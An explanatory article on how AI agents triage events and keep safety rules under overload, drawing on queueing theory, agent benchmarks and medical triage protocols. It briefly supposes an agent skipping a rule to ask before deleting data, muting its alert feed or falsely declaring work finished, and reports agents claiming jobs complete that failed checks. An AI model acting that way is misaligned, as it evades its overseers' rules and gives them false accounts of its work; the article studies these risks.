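# How AI agents triage and keep to safety rules when events arrive faster than they can handle them

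## What overload means for an AI agent

An AI agent is overloaded when events reach it faster than it can handle them. An event is anything that arrives and may need action, such as an alert, a customer's request, a message or a patient. A surge is a short rise in arrivals that causes overload, and the backlog is the set of events still waiting to be handled.

Suppose an agent monitors the computers behind an online shop. On an ordinary night it receives about eight alerts a minute, most of them minor. It reads each one, looks up the machine concerned, and then fixes the problem, closes the alert or wakes an engineer. One night a storage unit fails. Every program that keeps data there starts to time out, then so do the programs that depend on them, and each raises its own alerts. The agent receives 300 alerts in ten minutes. One identifies the failed storage unit, which is the cause of nearly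 all the others. Another, unrelated to the failure, reports a login to the payments database from an unknown machine. A dozen more warn that disks are filling up. The agent could clear those dozen in seconds by deleting old log files, but it has a standing instruction to ask an engineer before it deletes anything.

It can't give all 300 proper attention in those ten minutes. Which ones suffer, and how, depends partly on how the agent works.

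### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can't restart a server on its own. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools (functions that search a log, restart a program or page an engineer), some form of memory, and a loop in which to act. The model's context window limits how much text it can take in at one time.

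*Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop from the perspective of the servers that run such models. The harness sends the model a text that begins with standing instructions and the task. The model replies, typically with a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, appends the reply and the tool's output to the text, and sends it all back for the next turn. The model keeps nothing between turns, so the harness must send the full text every time, and the text grows with each turn of the session. In the real workloads that Zou and colleagues recorded, half of all turns followed the previous one within 21 seconds and nine in ten within about two minutes. An alert that needs five turns could easily occupy a session for a minute and a half.

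### Three limits

The first limit an agent can hit is the size of its context window. Three hundred alerts, each with a log extract and a tool result or two, may not fit together. The harness then has to leave some out or summarize the earlier history, a step known as compaction that poses its own risk to safety rules.

Speed also limits how many events an agent can handle. The model has to process the text it receives before it can reply, and the computing needed for one central step grows with the square of the text's length. Servers avoid most of this work by storing the results for text they have already processed. In the workloads that Zou and colleagues studied, about 81% of requests could reuse stored results for at least nine tenths of their text. New sessions have little to reuse. When requests climbed steeply between 06:30 and 08:00, new or long-idle sessions made up a larger share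 of them, each request needed more computing on average, and the servers' processing rate fell as arrivals rose. The study measured servers rather than an agent's judgement, but a fault that opens hundreds of new investigations at once would plausibly have the same effect, so an agent's speed on a quiet night may overstate its speed in a surge.

The agent's capacity also depends on the tools, machines and people it relies on. The log search may accept only a limited number of queries a minute, or may itself run on the failed storage. Suppose that one alert in five needs permission for some step from the engineer on call, who can answer one question a minute. Then the agent can properly finish only five alerts a minute, and a faster model would just leave more questions waiting for the engineer.

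The tightest limit in the whole arrangement therefore sets an agent's capacity, the number of events it can handle properly per unit of time. An agent that stops asking permission finishes more alerts a minute, but its capacity hasn't grown, because it isn't handling those alerts properly.

### How waiting grows with load

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes load with two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of events arriving per minute, and the capacity, μ, is the number the agent can handle per minute. Their ratio, ρ = λ/μ, is the utilisation. With eight alerts a minute and a capacity of ten, utilisation is 0.8, so the agent is busy 80% of the time.

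In the simplest model of a queue, one server takes events in order of arrival, the events arrive at random and independently of one another, and handling times vary at random around an average of 1/μ. The mean wait before handling starts is then

W = (1/μ) · ρ/(1−ρ)

The factor ρ/(1−ρ) is the long-run average number of events waiting or being handled. A new arrival has to wait for all of them, and the other factor, 1/μ, is the average time each one takes.

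An agent with a capacity of ten events a minute takes an average of six seconds to handle each one (1/μ). At 50% utilisation, an event also waits six seconds on average. The average wait rises to 24 seconds at 80% utilisation, 54 seconds at 90%, nearly two minutes at 95%, and almost ten minutes at 99%. It rises so steeply because random arrivals bunch, and only spare capacity, the 1−ρ in the denominator, can clear a bunch. Near full load, halving the spare capacity roughly doubles the wait. The agent also can't save idle time from a quiet spell for later.

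Queueing times in real systems can grow faster than the formula predicts. Zou and colleagues replayed two one-hour recordings of agent requests on a cluster of eight graphics processors, keeping every session on the machine that had served its first request. At an average utilisation of 29%, requests queued for 0.7 seconds on average. At 45%, they queued for 2.7 seconds, about half of the total wait for the first word of a reply. The formula predicts that queueing time would roughly double between those two loads, but it nearly quadrupled. Tying sessions to machines lets work pile up on some while others stand idle, so some machines can be close to full even when average utilisation is low.

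The formula doesn't apply above full load. At ρ = 3, for example, it gives a wait of minus nine seconds. It describes a long-run average, which doesn't exist in overload because the backlog keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts. The usual remedy is to treat arriving and handled events as steady flows and track the backlog. *Responding to Unexpected Overloads in Large-Scale Service Systems* (Perry and Whitt, 2009) uses a model of this type for the period of an overload.

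The shop's agent can handle 10 alerts a minute. Normally 8 arrive each minute, but during the surge 30 arrive each minute for 10 minutes, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 200. After the surge, 8 new alerts still arrive each minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 2 a minute and takes 100 minutes to clear. The 10-minute surge therefore causes delays for an hour and 50 minutes. The 1,100 alerts that arrive in that time wait 10 minutes on average, compared with 24 seconds on a normal night. If the agent works in order of arrival and the suspicious login came at the very end of the surge, the agent gets to it 20 minutes later.

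(The figures are invented, and ten a minute is brisk. At the pace of the turns that Zou and colleagues recorded, an agent would need several sessions side by side, or several alerts to a turn.)

In general, the time to clear the backlog equals the length of the surge multiplied by (surge rate − capacity) and divided by (capacity − normal rate). When the normal rate is close to capacity, the divisor is small, so a slight increase in normal arrivals can greatly lengthen the clearing time. With normal arrivals of 9 a minute instead of 8, the same surge takes 200 minutes to clear, although the two agents would seem much the same on an ordinary night. The formula assumes that the agent works as well after the surge as before it.

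### Seven responses to overload

People under overload don't handle every event in the same way and at the same rate, as the arithmetic assumes an agent does. In his 1960 paper *Information input overload and psychopathology*, the American psychologist James G. Miller argued that living systems of every size show similar performance curves under overload and use similar defences. The seven responses he named carry over readily to an agent on alert duty.

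| Response | What it means | Example in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaving some events unhandled | It never opens 40 of the 300 alerts |
| Error | Handling events wrongly | It restarts the wrong server |
| Queuing | Putting events off until there is time | It leaves the disk warnings for later |
| Filtering | Handling some types of event and ignoring others | It reads only alerts marked "critical" |
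| Approximation | Giving a rougher response | It closes 60 similar alerts as "storage fault" without checking each |
| Using several channels | Spreading the work over parallel routes | It starts five copies of itself and divides the alerts |
| Escape | Leaving the situation or cutting off the input | It mutes the alert feed, or declares the job finished |

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, gives a nearly identical list for people at work: reduced precision, filtering, cutting categories, queuing, omission, decentralisation and escape. Miller's approximation covers reduced precision and cutting categories, and decentralisation corresponds to using several channels. Error is reasonably left out, since the list covers strategies people use to get work done in time, and nobody adopts error as a strategy. Hollnagel thinks these strategies usually serve people well. Queuing the disk warnings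 makes sense if the storage fault comes first, and filtering by the "critical" label makes sense unless the login alert has a lower label.

The evidence behind Miller's list, described by Miller and Miller in *Applications of Living Systems Theory*, comes from experiments on single nerve fibres from frogs, the optic tracts of rats, individual people, groups of three, and laboratory "organisations" of nine. In each case output rose with input, levelled off, and then fell towards zero. The individual subjects watched arrows appear in up to eight slots on a screen, at up to 24 film frames a second, and pressed the button that matched each arrow. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, explains that Miller thought responses like those listed above let output decline gradually where it would otherwise drop to zero at once. Taylor also cites the American Stock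 Exchange, where orders suddenly quadrupled in 1959 and the handling of information eventually broke down.

Bergström (1995), in *Information input overload, does it exist?*, did not find the same curve. Students were given arithmetic problems at ever shorter intervals. They became confused at a critical rate, but their output then slowly rose again. The study had only seven individual samples and five groups, so its result is more a reason for caution about the curve than a refutation of it.

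A deeper objection is that Miller's subjects had to take in whatever the screen showed them. Rudd and Rudd point out in *Coping with Information Load* that people normally choose what to take in, and they distinguish the information available to a person from the load the person actually takes on. In many of the studies they review, more information did no harm or even improved decisions. But several of those studies set no time limit, so they are a poor guide to what happens in a surge.

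For agents, the distinction between supply and load depends largely on how the harness is designed. A harness that adds every new alert to the model's text puts the agent in the position of Miller's subjects, while one that keeps alerts in a list for the agent to search when it is ready leaves it some choice. Taylor proposed that people become confused when they can't complete a plan, however much input they receive. An agent that is halfway through moving data off the failing storage unit when 30 new alerts appear in its text could be in that position, though this is a parallel with people, not a finding about agents.

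### Three questions about an overloaded agent

Miller's curves record how much gets done, which is only one of three things worth knowing for the shop. In the ten minutes of the surge, the agent can handle 100 alerts. If it takes them in order of arrival, it may spend all ten minutes on symptoms of the storage fault. If it finds the alert that names the storage unit and handles that first, most of the others may resolve themselves. The number of alerts handled could be the same in both cases, or lower in the second. The difference is in triage, which means deciding which events to handle first, later or not at all when there isn't time for all of them. Triage can go wrong by ranking an event as less urgent than it is (under-triage, as with the login alert) or more urgent than it is (over-triage).

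A safety rule is a standing limit on what the agent may do, such as an instruction to ask before deleting data. An agent can triage well and still break such a rule, for example by ranking every alert correctly but deleting the logs without asking. The violation rate is the proportion of times the agent breaks a rule when one applies.

Overload might affect whether an agent follows its safety rules, because skipping the checks they require clears the queue faster. Suppose that two of the six seconds the shop's agent spends on an average alert go on these checks. Without them, it would handle 15 alerts a minute, and the same surge would leave a backlog of 150, which would clear in about 21 minutes instead of 100. A system that rewarded the agent for short queues would therefore reward it for skipping the checks. Only experiments can show whether agents really do this under load, and no published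 experiment appears to have measured triage, rule-following and recovery together in one overloaded agent.

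## How agents' work declines as load rises

The queueing arithmetic used a fixed capacity for the shop agent of ten alerts a minute, however many are waiting. Experiments suggest that capacity changes with the load. Some experiments put many items into one text and have the model handle them together. Others send new work while the agent is still busy with earlier work, which is closer to what happens on the night the storage unit fails.

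### Too many items in one text

A model that handles every item correctly one at a time can still make mistakes when it gets them in a batch. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models eight simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a number is odd, or whether "apple" in a sentence means the company or the fruit. They first ran each item alone and kept only those that every model got right. Then they gave the models batches of 2 to 2,000 of these items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Only an exact total counted as correct.

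Success rates fell slightly at roughly 20 to 100 items and noticeably for every model above 200. At 1,000 items, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000, every model was below 20%. Shuffling the items made little difference. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests date from around March 2026, so the latest models may stay accurate with more items.

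A bigger batch is also a longer text, so either the number of items or the length could cause the decline. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues added the same few filler sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") to every item, which raised the average length from about 136 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 326. With the number of items unchanged, success rates stayed about the same. They also built batches from their longest and shortest items, so that length varied widely at each batch size. Across all the batches, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. Among batches with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

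Longer input can still hurt performance by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models got worse at mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could recite all the relevant evidence word for word. The padding in the batch experiment was repetitive and easy to ignore, and Chen and colleagues didn't try extremely long inputs. Still, alerts are much more like the items in that experiment than like a long document, so splitting the shop's 300 alerts into six batches of 50 would probably help more than trimming the log extract attached to each alert.

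When models left items out, their answers rarely included a warning. In a variant of the experiment, 12 of the cheaper models had to give an answer for each item before the total. Items were missing in 171 of 4,620 runs, almost always when there were 500 or more to process. Only 27 of those 171 answers suggested working in smaller batches, and 19 of them came from a single model, GPT-5 Nano. An engineer reading the other answers would have had to count the entries to notice that some were missing.

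Unlike these models, an agent could write a short program to do the counting, or open the alerts one at a time. The experiment therefore applies most directly to a harness that puts everything into the model's prompt and asks for one answer.

### Too many instructions at once

Instructions also add to a model's load, since it has to follow all of them while it works. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

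Accuracy declined in three ways as the number of instructions rose. The strongest reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, stayed almost perfect up to about 150 instructions and then declined. Other models declined steadily over the whole range. The weakest dropped steeply within the first few dozen instructions and then levelled off at between 7% and 15%. With short lists, models often used a near variant of a required word, such as "accountable" for "accountability", but as the list grew they increasingly left required words out. They were also more likely to follow instructions near the top of the list. This effect was strongest at 150 to 200 instructions and faded above 300, where failures were spread more evenly.

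The percentages are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 post from a company that sells monitoring software for AI applications, reports a repeat of the test in which new models scored 100% at 500 words. Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half by 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't miss half until about 5,000, when GPT-5.5 still included 99%.

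Some failures were of a new kind. With very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and delivered little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical. For an agent on alert duty, stopping with an explanation is far better, because a person or a program can act on it.

Including a given word is about as easy as an instruction gets, so these figures don't show how many operating rules an agent can obey. The original test also found that some models slowed down as instructions were added, which matters more in a surge of events than in writing a report. Between 10 and 250 instructions, the time OpenAI's o3 took to answer rose from 26 seconds to 220, and o4-mini's rose from 12 seconds to 436. GPT-4o took 9 to 13 seconds throughout, but its accuracy fell quickly. If a model keeps its accuracy by thinking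 for longer, it handles fewer events per minute, and the backlog grows faster than the queueing formula would predict from the model's speed on a quiet night.

### Work that arrives while the agent is busy

Most agents take in nothing new in the middle of a turn. They read, think and act in a cycle, so an alert that arrives while an agent is thinking waits until it next reads its input. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training on turn-based exchanges. Developers have built systems that work differently for particular uses, such as voice assistants that listen while they speak, but an ordinary agent has to handle new arrivals between turns.

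The fullest test of how well agents do this is AOS-Bench, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. They gave each agent one computer with four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A separate program released jobs, such as compiling software, training a text classifier or processing data, on a schedule the agent couldn't see. The agent could list the jobs released so far, claim one by marking it as taken, and either do it itself or hand it to a subagent, another copy of the model working alongside it. Automatic checkers graded the files left on the machine at the end, and a job the agent never claimed generally scored zero.

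The medium workloads had ten jobs arriving over 20 minutes, with a limit of 150 minutes for the whole run. The heavy ones had 20 jobs, half of them more demanding, arriving over an hour, with a limit of 240 minutes. For comparison, each system also did every job separately, with the machine to itself. Those times show that no system could have finished an average heavy workload within the limit by doing the jobs one by one. GLM-5.3 would have needed 722 minutes, and even the fastest system, GPT-5.6-sol, would have needed 246.

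The table gives the average score per job, in per cent, and the share of heavy jobs that each system never claimed.

| Model and harness | Medium, alone | Medium, stream | Heavy, alone | Heavy, stream | Heavy jobs never claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.5 | 79.7 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex | 85.3 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 30% |
| Kimi-K3, Kimi Code | 74.3 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 | 15% |
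| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 74.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 79.5 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 35.4 | 48% |

On heavy workloads, every system lost between 13 and 23 points. On medium workloads, losses ranged from 2 to 25 points, and performance on single jobs was a poor predictor of them. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 were less than a point apart when given one job at a time, but 14 points apart in the stream. All five systems still got more done per minute in the stream than one job at a time, but not enough to keep up with the work arriving. GPT-5.6-sol's gain on heavy workloads was very small.

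Very little of the heavy loss came from doing jobs badly. Zhu and colleagues sorted the lost points by how each job had ended. Jobs that the agent never claimed, left unfinished at the time limit, or finished only after the machine had gone over its memory allowance accounted for 7.3 of the 13 points Claude Opus 5 lost. For the other four systems, they accounted for between 16 and 26 points. In three of those systems this was more than the whole loss, because normally completed jobs scored slightly better in the stream than alone, possibly because one job's files can sometimes satisfy the checker for another. In Miller's terms, the agents responded to overload mainly with omission and queuing, and hardly at all with error.

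Jobs went unclaimed because the agents kept working on the few they already had while the list of waiting jobs grew. In 6 of its 15 heavy runs, GLM-5.3 worked on one or two jobs at a time and never claimed more than half of the 20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never held more than three at once in any heavy run. Both models stayed busy; in those six runs, GLM-5.3 issued 145 to 281 commands per run but used the tool for taking on new work only 12 to 17 times. In the shop example, an agent like this would spend the whole surge on one timed-out server and never see the login alert.

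Zhu and colleagues tried four policies with GLM-5.3, on the same jobs and arrival times, to see whether a simple rule would do better than the agent's own judgement.

| Policy | Medium score | Heavy score | Heavy jobs claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job at a time | 39.5 | 28.6 | 30% |
| Always two at a time | 56.6 | 42.8 | 54% |
| Agent decides | 53.9 | 44.4 | 76% |
| Agent decides, with written advice | 60.2 | 39.2 | 86% |

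A fixed rule of always running two jobs at once came within four points of the best policy on both tiers. With the written advice, the agent claimed more of the heavy jobs but completed fewer of them successfully. So most of the gain came from running more than one job at a time, and the agent's own management added little. The median use of the four processors stayed below 30% under every policy while jobs were waiting, so processing power wasn't the obstacle.

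The four policies have been compared only on GLM-5.3, which manages work poorly, so the results are too narrow to show that agents in general can't manage their own workload. Claude Opus 5 claimed every heavy job, held between 6 and 19 at its peak, and lost the least of the five models. A fixed limit of two might well have worsened its results.

The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Depending on the policy, 9% to 23% of the jobs that GLM-5.3 reported as complete failed the check, and the share was highest when the model had the written advice. Judging the backlog by the agent's list of finished work would have overstated how fast it was shrinking.

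AOS-Bench leaves out much of what makes the shop's night difficult. Its jobs have no individual deadlines and are all worth the same. The program hands them out in order of arrival, so the agent can't choose which to take next. There are no safety rules, and each run stops at its limit, with no quiet period afterwards to observe the agent's recovery. The results under heavy load also rest on only five sets of jobs. They are good evidence that agents complete far fewer jobs when work arrives in a stream, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking in the table.

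### When thinking takes too long

Unlike jobs that take an hour, many alerts can't wait a few minutes. In two further benchmarks, time keeps passing while the model thinks.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had agents play three simple video games that don't pause. The agent crosses a busy road in one, steers a growing snake towards food in another, and cooks with a partner in the third. Time is measured in tokens, so the game advances one step each time the model produces a set number of them. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game makes a default one, such as carrying straight on.

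This set-up, the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, let the researchers vary difficulty and speed separately. They made each decision harder, for example by adding obstacles for the snake, and they made the game faster by cutting the tokens allowed per step from 32,000 to 4,000. They compared a fast agent, which answers within every step, with a slow one, which reasons at length and then carries out a plan of several moves. The fast agent used DeepSeek V3 and the slow one used DeepSeek R1, both from around the start of 2025.

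On a scale from 0 to 1, the fast agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the decisions got harder, but it did not change with the speed of the game. The slow agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the game sped up. In one of the snake games, the fast agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. The slow agent predicted that trap, but it was reasoning about where the snake had been some steps earlier, and it crashed because its plan no longer matched the board.

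When Wen and colleagues stopped the slow agent, R1, at the token limit, it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the fast agent, because most of its truncated reasoning contained no usable move. They got better results by running a fast and a slow model together. The fast model picks each move while reading the slow model's unfinished reasoning, and this combined design still scored 0.50 on the hardest games and 0.58 on the fastest.

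"Load" in these games means harder decisions, not more events, so they test the effect of faster events only indirectly. Still, both failures could happen in the shop. A fast agent might restart each server as it times out and never get to the storage unit, while a slow one might work out an excellent recovery plan that is five minutes out of date.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name with more everyday tasks. It simulates a smartphone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar, and one group of its tasks depends on timing. In one of these, the agent has to message some colleagues about who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and the best on the timed tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed 8.5% of them.

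GPT-5 completed fewer timed tasks the more it reasoned, falling from 5.2% at its minimal reasoning setting to 2.3% at low and 0.0% at high. On untimed tasks that required a long series of actions, its score rose from 32% to 53% to 69% across the same settings. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time GPT-5 spent generating text, its score on the timed tasks at the high setting rose from zero to 34.4%, which means it had been able to do about a third of them but had been too slow.

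Newer models may score much higher, so these percentages are weak evidence of how agents perform at the end of 2026. But as long as thinking takes time, an agent that thinks longer will risk answering too late. This also makes it harder to choose a model for handling alerts, since the one that does best on an untimed test could be the worst in a surge.

### Gradual or sudden?

Part of the answer depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose a model gets each item right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the batch, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets all n items right is

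P(all n right) = 0.999ⁿ

If a model handles each item correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of making no errors is 90% for 100 items, 61% for 500, 37% for 1,000 and 14% for 2,000. This curve looks a lot like the slip and collapse that Chen and colleagues found, although the model's error rate in this calculation stays constant. Scoring an exact total is close to all-or-nothing scoring, under which even a small, constant error rate makes the score collapse as the number of items grows.

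Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had fifteen models write short texts under 1 to 12 constraints at once, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs. On average, the models met a single constraint 72% of the time, and each added constraint multiplied the rate at which they met each one by about 0.92. With eight constraints, they met 41% of them on average, but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. Failures were nearly independent of one another, so no particular pairing of constraints explained them.

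*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which requirements pile up, comes even closer to the simple calculation. The pass rate for each constraint stayed roughly level as more were added, and only the chance of meeting all of them fell. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models produced an answer that obeyed every rule once there were 80. GPT-5.5's results show how much scores can differ between counting the share of requirements met and counting only answers that meet them all. It could fit 99% of 5,000 required words into a report, but in Vasileva's test it met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Those constraints were harder to meet than the word requirements, but the scoring was also stricter because missing one constraint failed the whole answer.

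When performance declines gradually, no natural cutoff marks an agent's capacity, so researchers have to choose how many errors are acceptable. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) does this explicitly. It gives a model a list of word-replacement rules to apply to a meaningless text, and defines capacity as the number of rules the model can handle while making 95% of the replacements correctly. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, had a capacity of 37 or 38 rules, which halved when every word in the text needed replacing.

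All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the whole decline. If the mistakes in Chen and colleagues' batches had been rare and independent, a failed run would have contained one to three wrong items on average. In the variant with an answer for every item, the failed runs contained between 5 and 117, depending on the model. Mistakes were concentrated in particular runs, which suggests that the model sometimes failed at the task as a whole. IFScale's threshold pattern also appeared in the share of instructions followed, where all-or-nothing scoring can't produce it.

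In AOS-Bench, an agent's results could vary widely between runs of the same workload. Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 jobs in three runs of a 30-job workload with identical inputs. On one of the heavy workloads, GLM-5.3 claimed 20 jobs in one run and 8 in each of the other two. Kimi-K3's average was 22 jobs, but none of its three runs was close to that number. A smooth curve of averages can therefore hide an agent that either handles the workload or collapses, with load changing only the probability of each. Nobody has established what causes a run to collapse. Two of the six collapsed GLM-5.3 runs had undergone compaction, but Zhu and colleagues treat that only as a lead.

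In Miller's curve, output falls towards zero once input passes a certain rate. Wen and colleagues' slow agent followed almost exactly this pattern when the same games ran eight times as fast, while the fast agent didn't decline at all over the same range. For agents doing longer jobs, the nearest evidence comes from an AOS-Bench test in which Zhu and colleagues released all 20 heavy jobs to GLM-5.3 at once instead of spreading them over an hour. The agent claimed jobs much sooner, after about five minutes instead of 20, and its score fell by a third, from 44.4% to 29.9%. It took on so much work at once that it exceeded the memory allowance in 7 of 15 runs, up from 2 of 15. Some of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because the benchmark gives no credit for jobs finished after that point, even though the machine usually kept running. On a real machine with an enforced limit, the system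 could have killed those jobs partway through.

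## Choosing what to handle first

The jobs in AOS-Bench were all worth the same, so an agent lost nothing by putting a trivial job ahead of a vital one. In the shop, two of the 300 alerts (the failed storage unit and the login to the payments database) matter more than nearly all the others. Emergency medicine has written procedures for this kind of problem, because an ambulance crew at a crash with 100 casualties can't examine everyone properly before it starts moving people to hospital.

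### START and SALT

The most widely used procedure in the United States is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. Hoag Hospital and the Newport Beach Fire Department in California developed it in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, describes how the rescuer sorts people into four colours:

1. Everyone who can walk goes to a marked spot. They are green, meaning minor injuries.
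2. The rescuer checks whether each remaining person is breathing and, if not, opens the airway. A person who still doesn't breathe is black (dead or beyond help). One who starts breathing is red (immediate).
3. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute is red.
4. So is anyone with no pulse at the wrist, or whose skin takes over two seconds to regain its colour after the rescuer presses it.
5. So is anyone who can't follow a simple command.
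6. Everyone else is yellow, with serious injuries that can wait.

Ambulances take red patients first. The triage checks don't depend on the number of casualties or ambulances, so a person breathing 34 times a minute is red whether the crash has five victims or 500.

SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and transport) is newer and does take resources into account. In *Mass Casualty Triage*, Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008) compared nine existing systems, found that none had enough evidence to justify adopting it, and proposed SALT for use across the United States.

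It works in two stages. In the first, the rescuer asks everyone who can walk to go to a marked spot, then asks the rest to wave. People who do neither, and people who are obviously bleeding heavily, come first for individual assessment, followed by those who wave and then those who walked. This stage takes very little time and only sets the order of assessment, without assigning anyone a category. Walkers are still assessed individually later, since some of them have injuries that need treatment.

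In the second wave, the rescuer goes from person to person and first does anything quick that might save a life, such as stopping major bleeding or opening an airway. Anyone not breathing after that is tagged black. The flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* then has four checks for everyone else: whether the person obeys commands or moves with purpose, has a pulse in a limb, breathes without distress, and has any major bleeding under control. Someone who passes all four is tagged green if the injuries are minor and yellow if not. Someone who fails any is tagged red if likely to survive with the resources at hand, and otherwise grey, or "expectant".

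The grey category reflects a change of aim. An ambulance crew normally does everything it can for each patient and treats the sickest first. Lerner and colleagues argue that when there are too many casualties for that, the aim has to become the best outcome for the greatest number. *Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation of Tools for Mass Casualty Incident Triage* (Nelson, Gabbard and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting order as red, yellow, grey, green, black. Some of the people closest to death therefore wait behind people who are fairly stable.

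Whether a patient is grey also depends on how much help is available. The same injuries could be grey when there are four ambulances for thirty victims and red when there are sixteen. Rescuers are supposed to recheck grey patients as help arrives. In the shop, a grey alert might be a corrupted copy of a database that takes 40 minutes to rebuild. The agent should start the rebuild at once on a quiet night, but during the surge it should probably wait until the queue is shorter.

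Lerner and colleagues say that SALT works only when all the casualties are at one scene at one time, and that it wouldn't suit a large biological incident, where patients turn up on different days in different places. This limit matters a good deal for agents because alerts keep arriving, so an agent would have to sort them repeatedly.

### How accurate the protocols are

*Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke et al., 2025), an update of the German guideline based on 25 studies from 2009 to 2021, found no triage procedure that was superior in every respect. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (Shaltout, Elbadri et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion, though from only four earlier reviews.

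The table shows how some of the procedures perform on patient records. Sensitivity is the share of critical patients that a procedure marks red, and specificity is the share of other patients that it does not mark red. The results in the first row are from Lerner and colleagues, and the rest are from Suda and colleagues. MPTT, the Modified Physiological Triage Tool, is a more recent procedure.

| Patients | Procedure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
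|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 trauma patients | START | 85% | 86% |
| 3,645 trauma patients at a military emergency department | START | 38.7% | 96.9% |
| The same 3,645 | MPTT | 69.9% | 65.3% |
| 31,093 injured children | START, with a version for young children | 54% | 85% |

START's sensitivity ranges from 39% to 85%, a wide spread for such a simple checklist, partly because the studies define "critical" differently. The military study, for instance, counted as critical anyone who needed an intervention from a fixed list. Lerner and colleagues point out that medicine has no agreed standard for a correct triage decision. None of the patients in these studies came from a mass-casualty incident.

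After a train crash in the United States in 2002, researchers compared the START triage categories that crews had given 132 patients with what later turned out to be wrong with them. The crews had categorized 48% of the patients correctly, rated 49% as more urgent than they were, and rated 2% as less urgent.

The 2% is weak evidence that the crew triaged well. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review of START studies, gives the sensitivity for red patients at that crash as 100%, with a confidence interval from 16% to 100%, which is what you get from two patients. When critical cases are this rare, under-triage as a share of all patients will be low almost whatever the crew does. An agent that ranked both of the shop's vital alerts as trivial would have under-triaged only 0.7% of the 300. Under-triage can also be common by this measure.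 *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes a study of 100 American trauma patients in which START under-triaged 33% and over-triaged 12%.

Over-triage is usually the safer mistake when there is capacity to spare. In a mass-casualty incident, however, a person wrongly marked as critical takes up staff and equipment that a critical patient needs. Lerner and colleagues cite surgeon Eric Frykberg's 2002 review of terrorist bombings, which found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor outcomes. Suda and colleagues cite the same review for a link between both over-triage and under-triage and deaths among the critically injured. This is a correlation across incidents, and a chaotic scene could cause both bad sorting and more deaths, but simple arithmetic can show how over-triage takes care away from critical patients.

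Suppose 20 of 100 casualties are critical, and the military figures apply. A crew using START marks about 10 people red, and 8 of them are critical. A crew using the MPTT marks about 42 people red, and 14 of them are critical. If the ambulances can take only 10 people and each crew picks at random among its reds, the START crew gets 8 critical patients to hospital and the MPTT crew gets about 3. With 42 places, the MPTT crew gets 14 critical patients to hospital, while the START crew gets about 12 by taking its 10 reds and filling the remaining places at random. The MPTT, the more cautious procedure, therefore gets more critical patients to hospital when there is enough room, but far fewer when places are short. An agent tuned during quiet periods to mark anything doubtful as urgent could have the same problem in a surge.

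### Cost of waiting divided by handling time

Triage colours rank people mostly by how badly they need help. Scheduling theory adds how long the help will take. If each waiting event costs a fixed amount per minute until somebody finishes it, the order with the lowest total cost is to take the event with the highest value of

c / t

where c is its cost per minute of waiting and t is the number of minutes it takes to handle. (The usual name is the cμ rule, since 1/t is the rate μ at which the agent can handle events of that type.)

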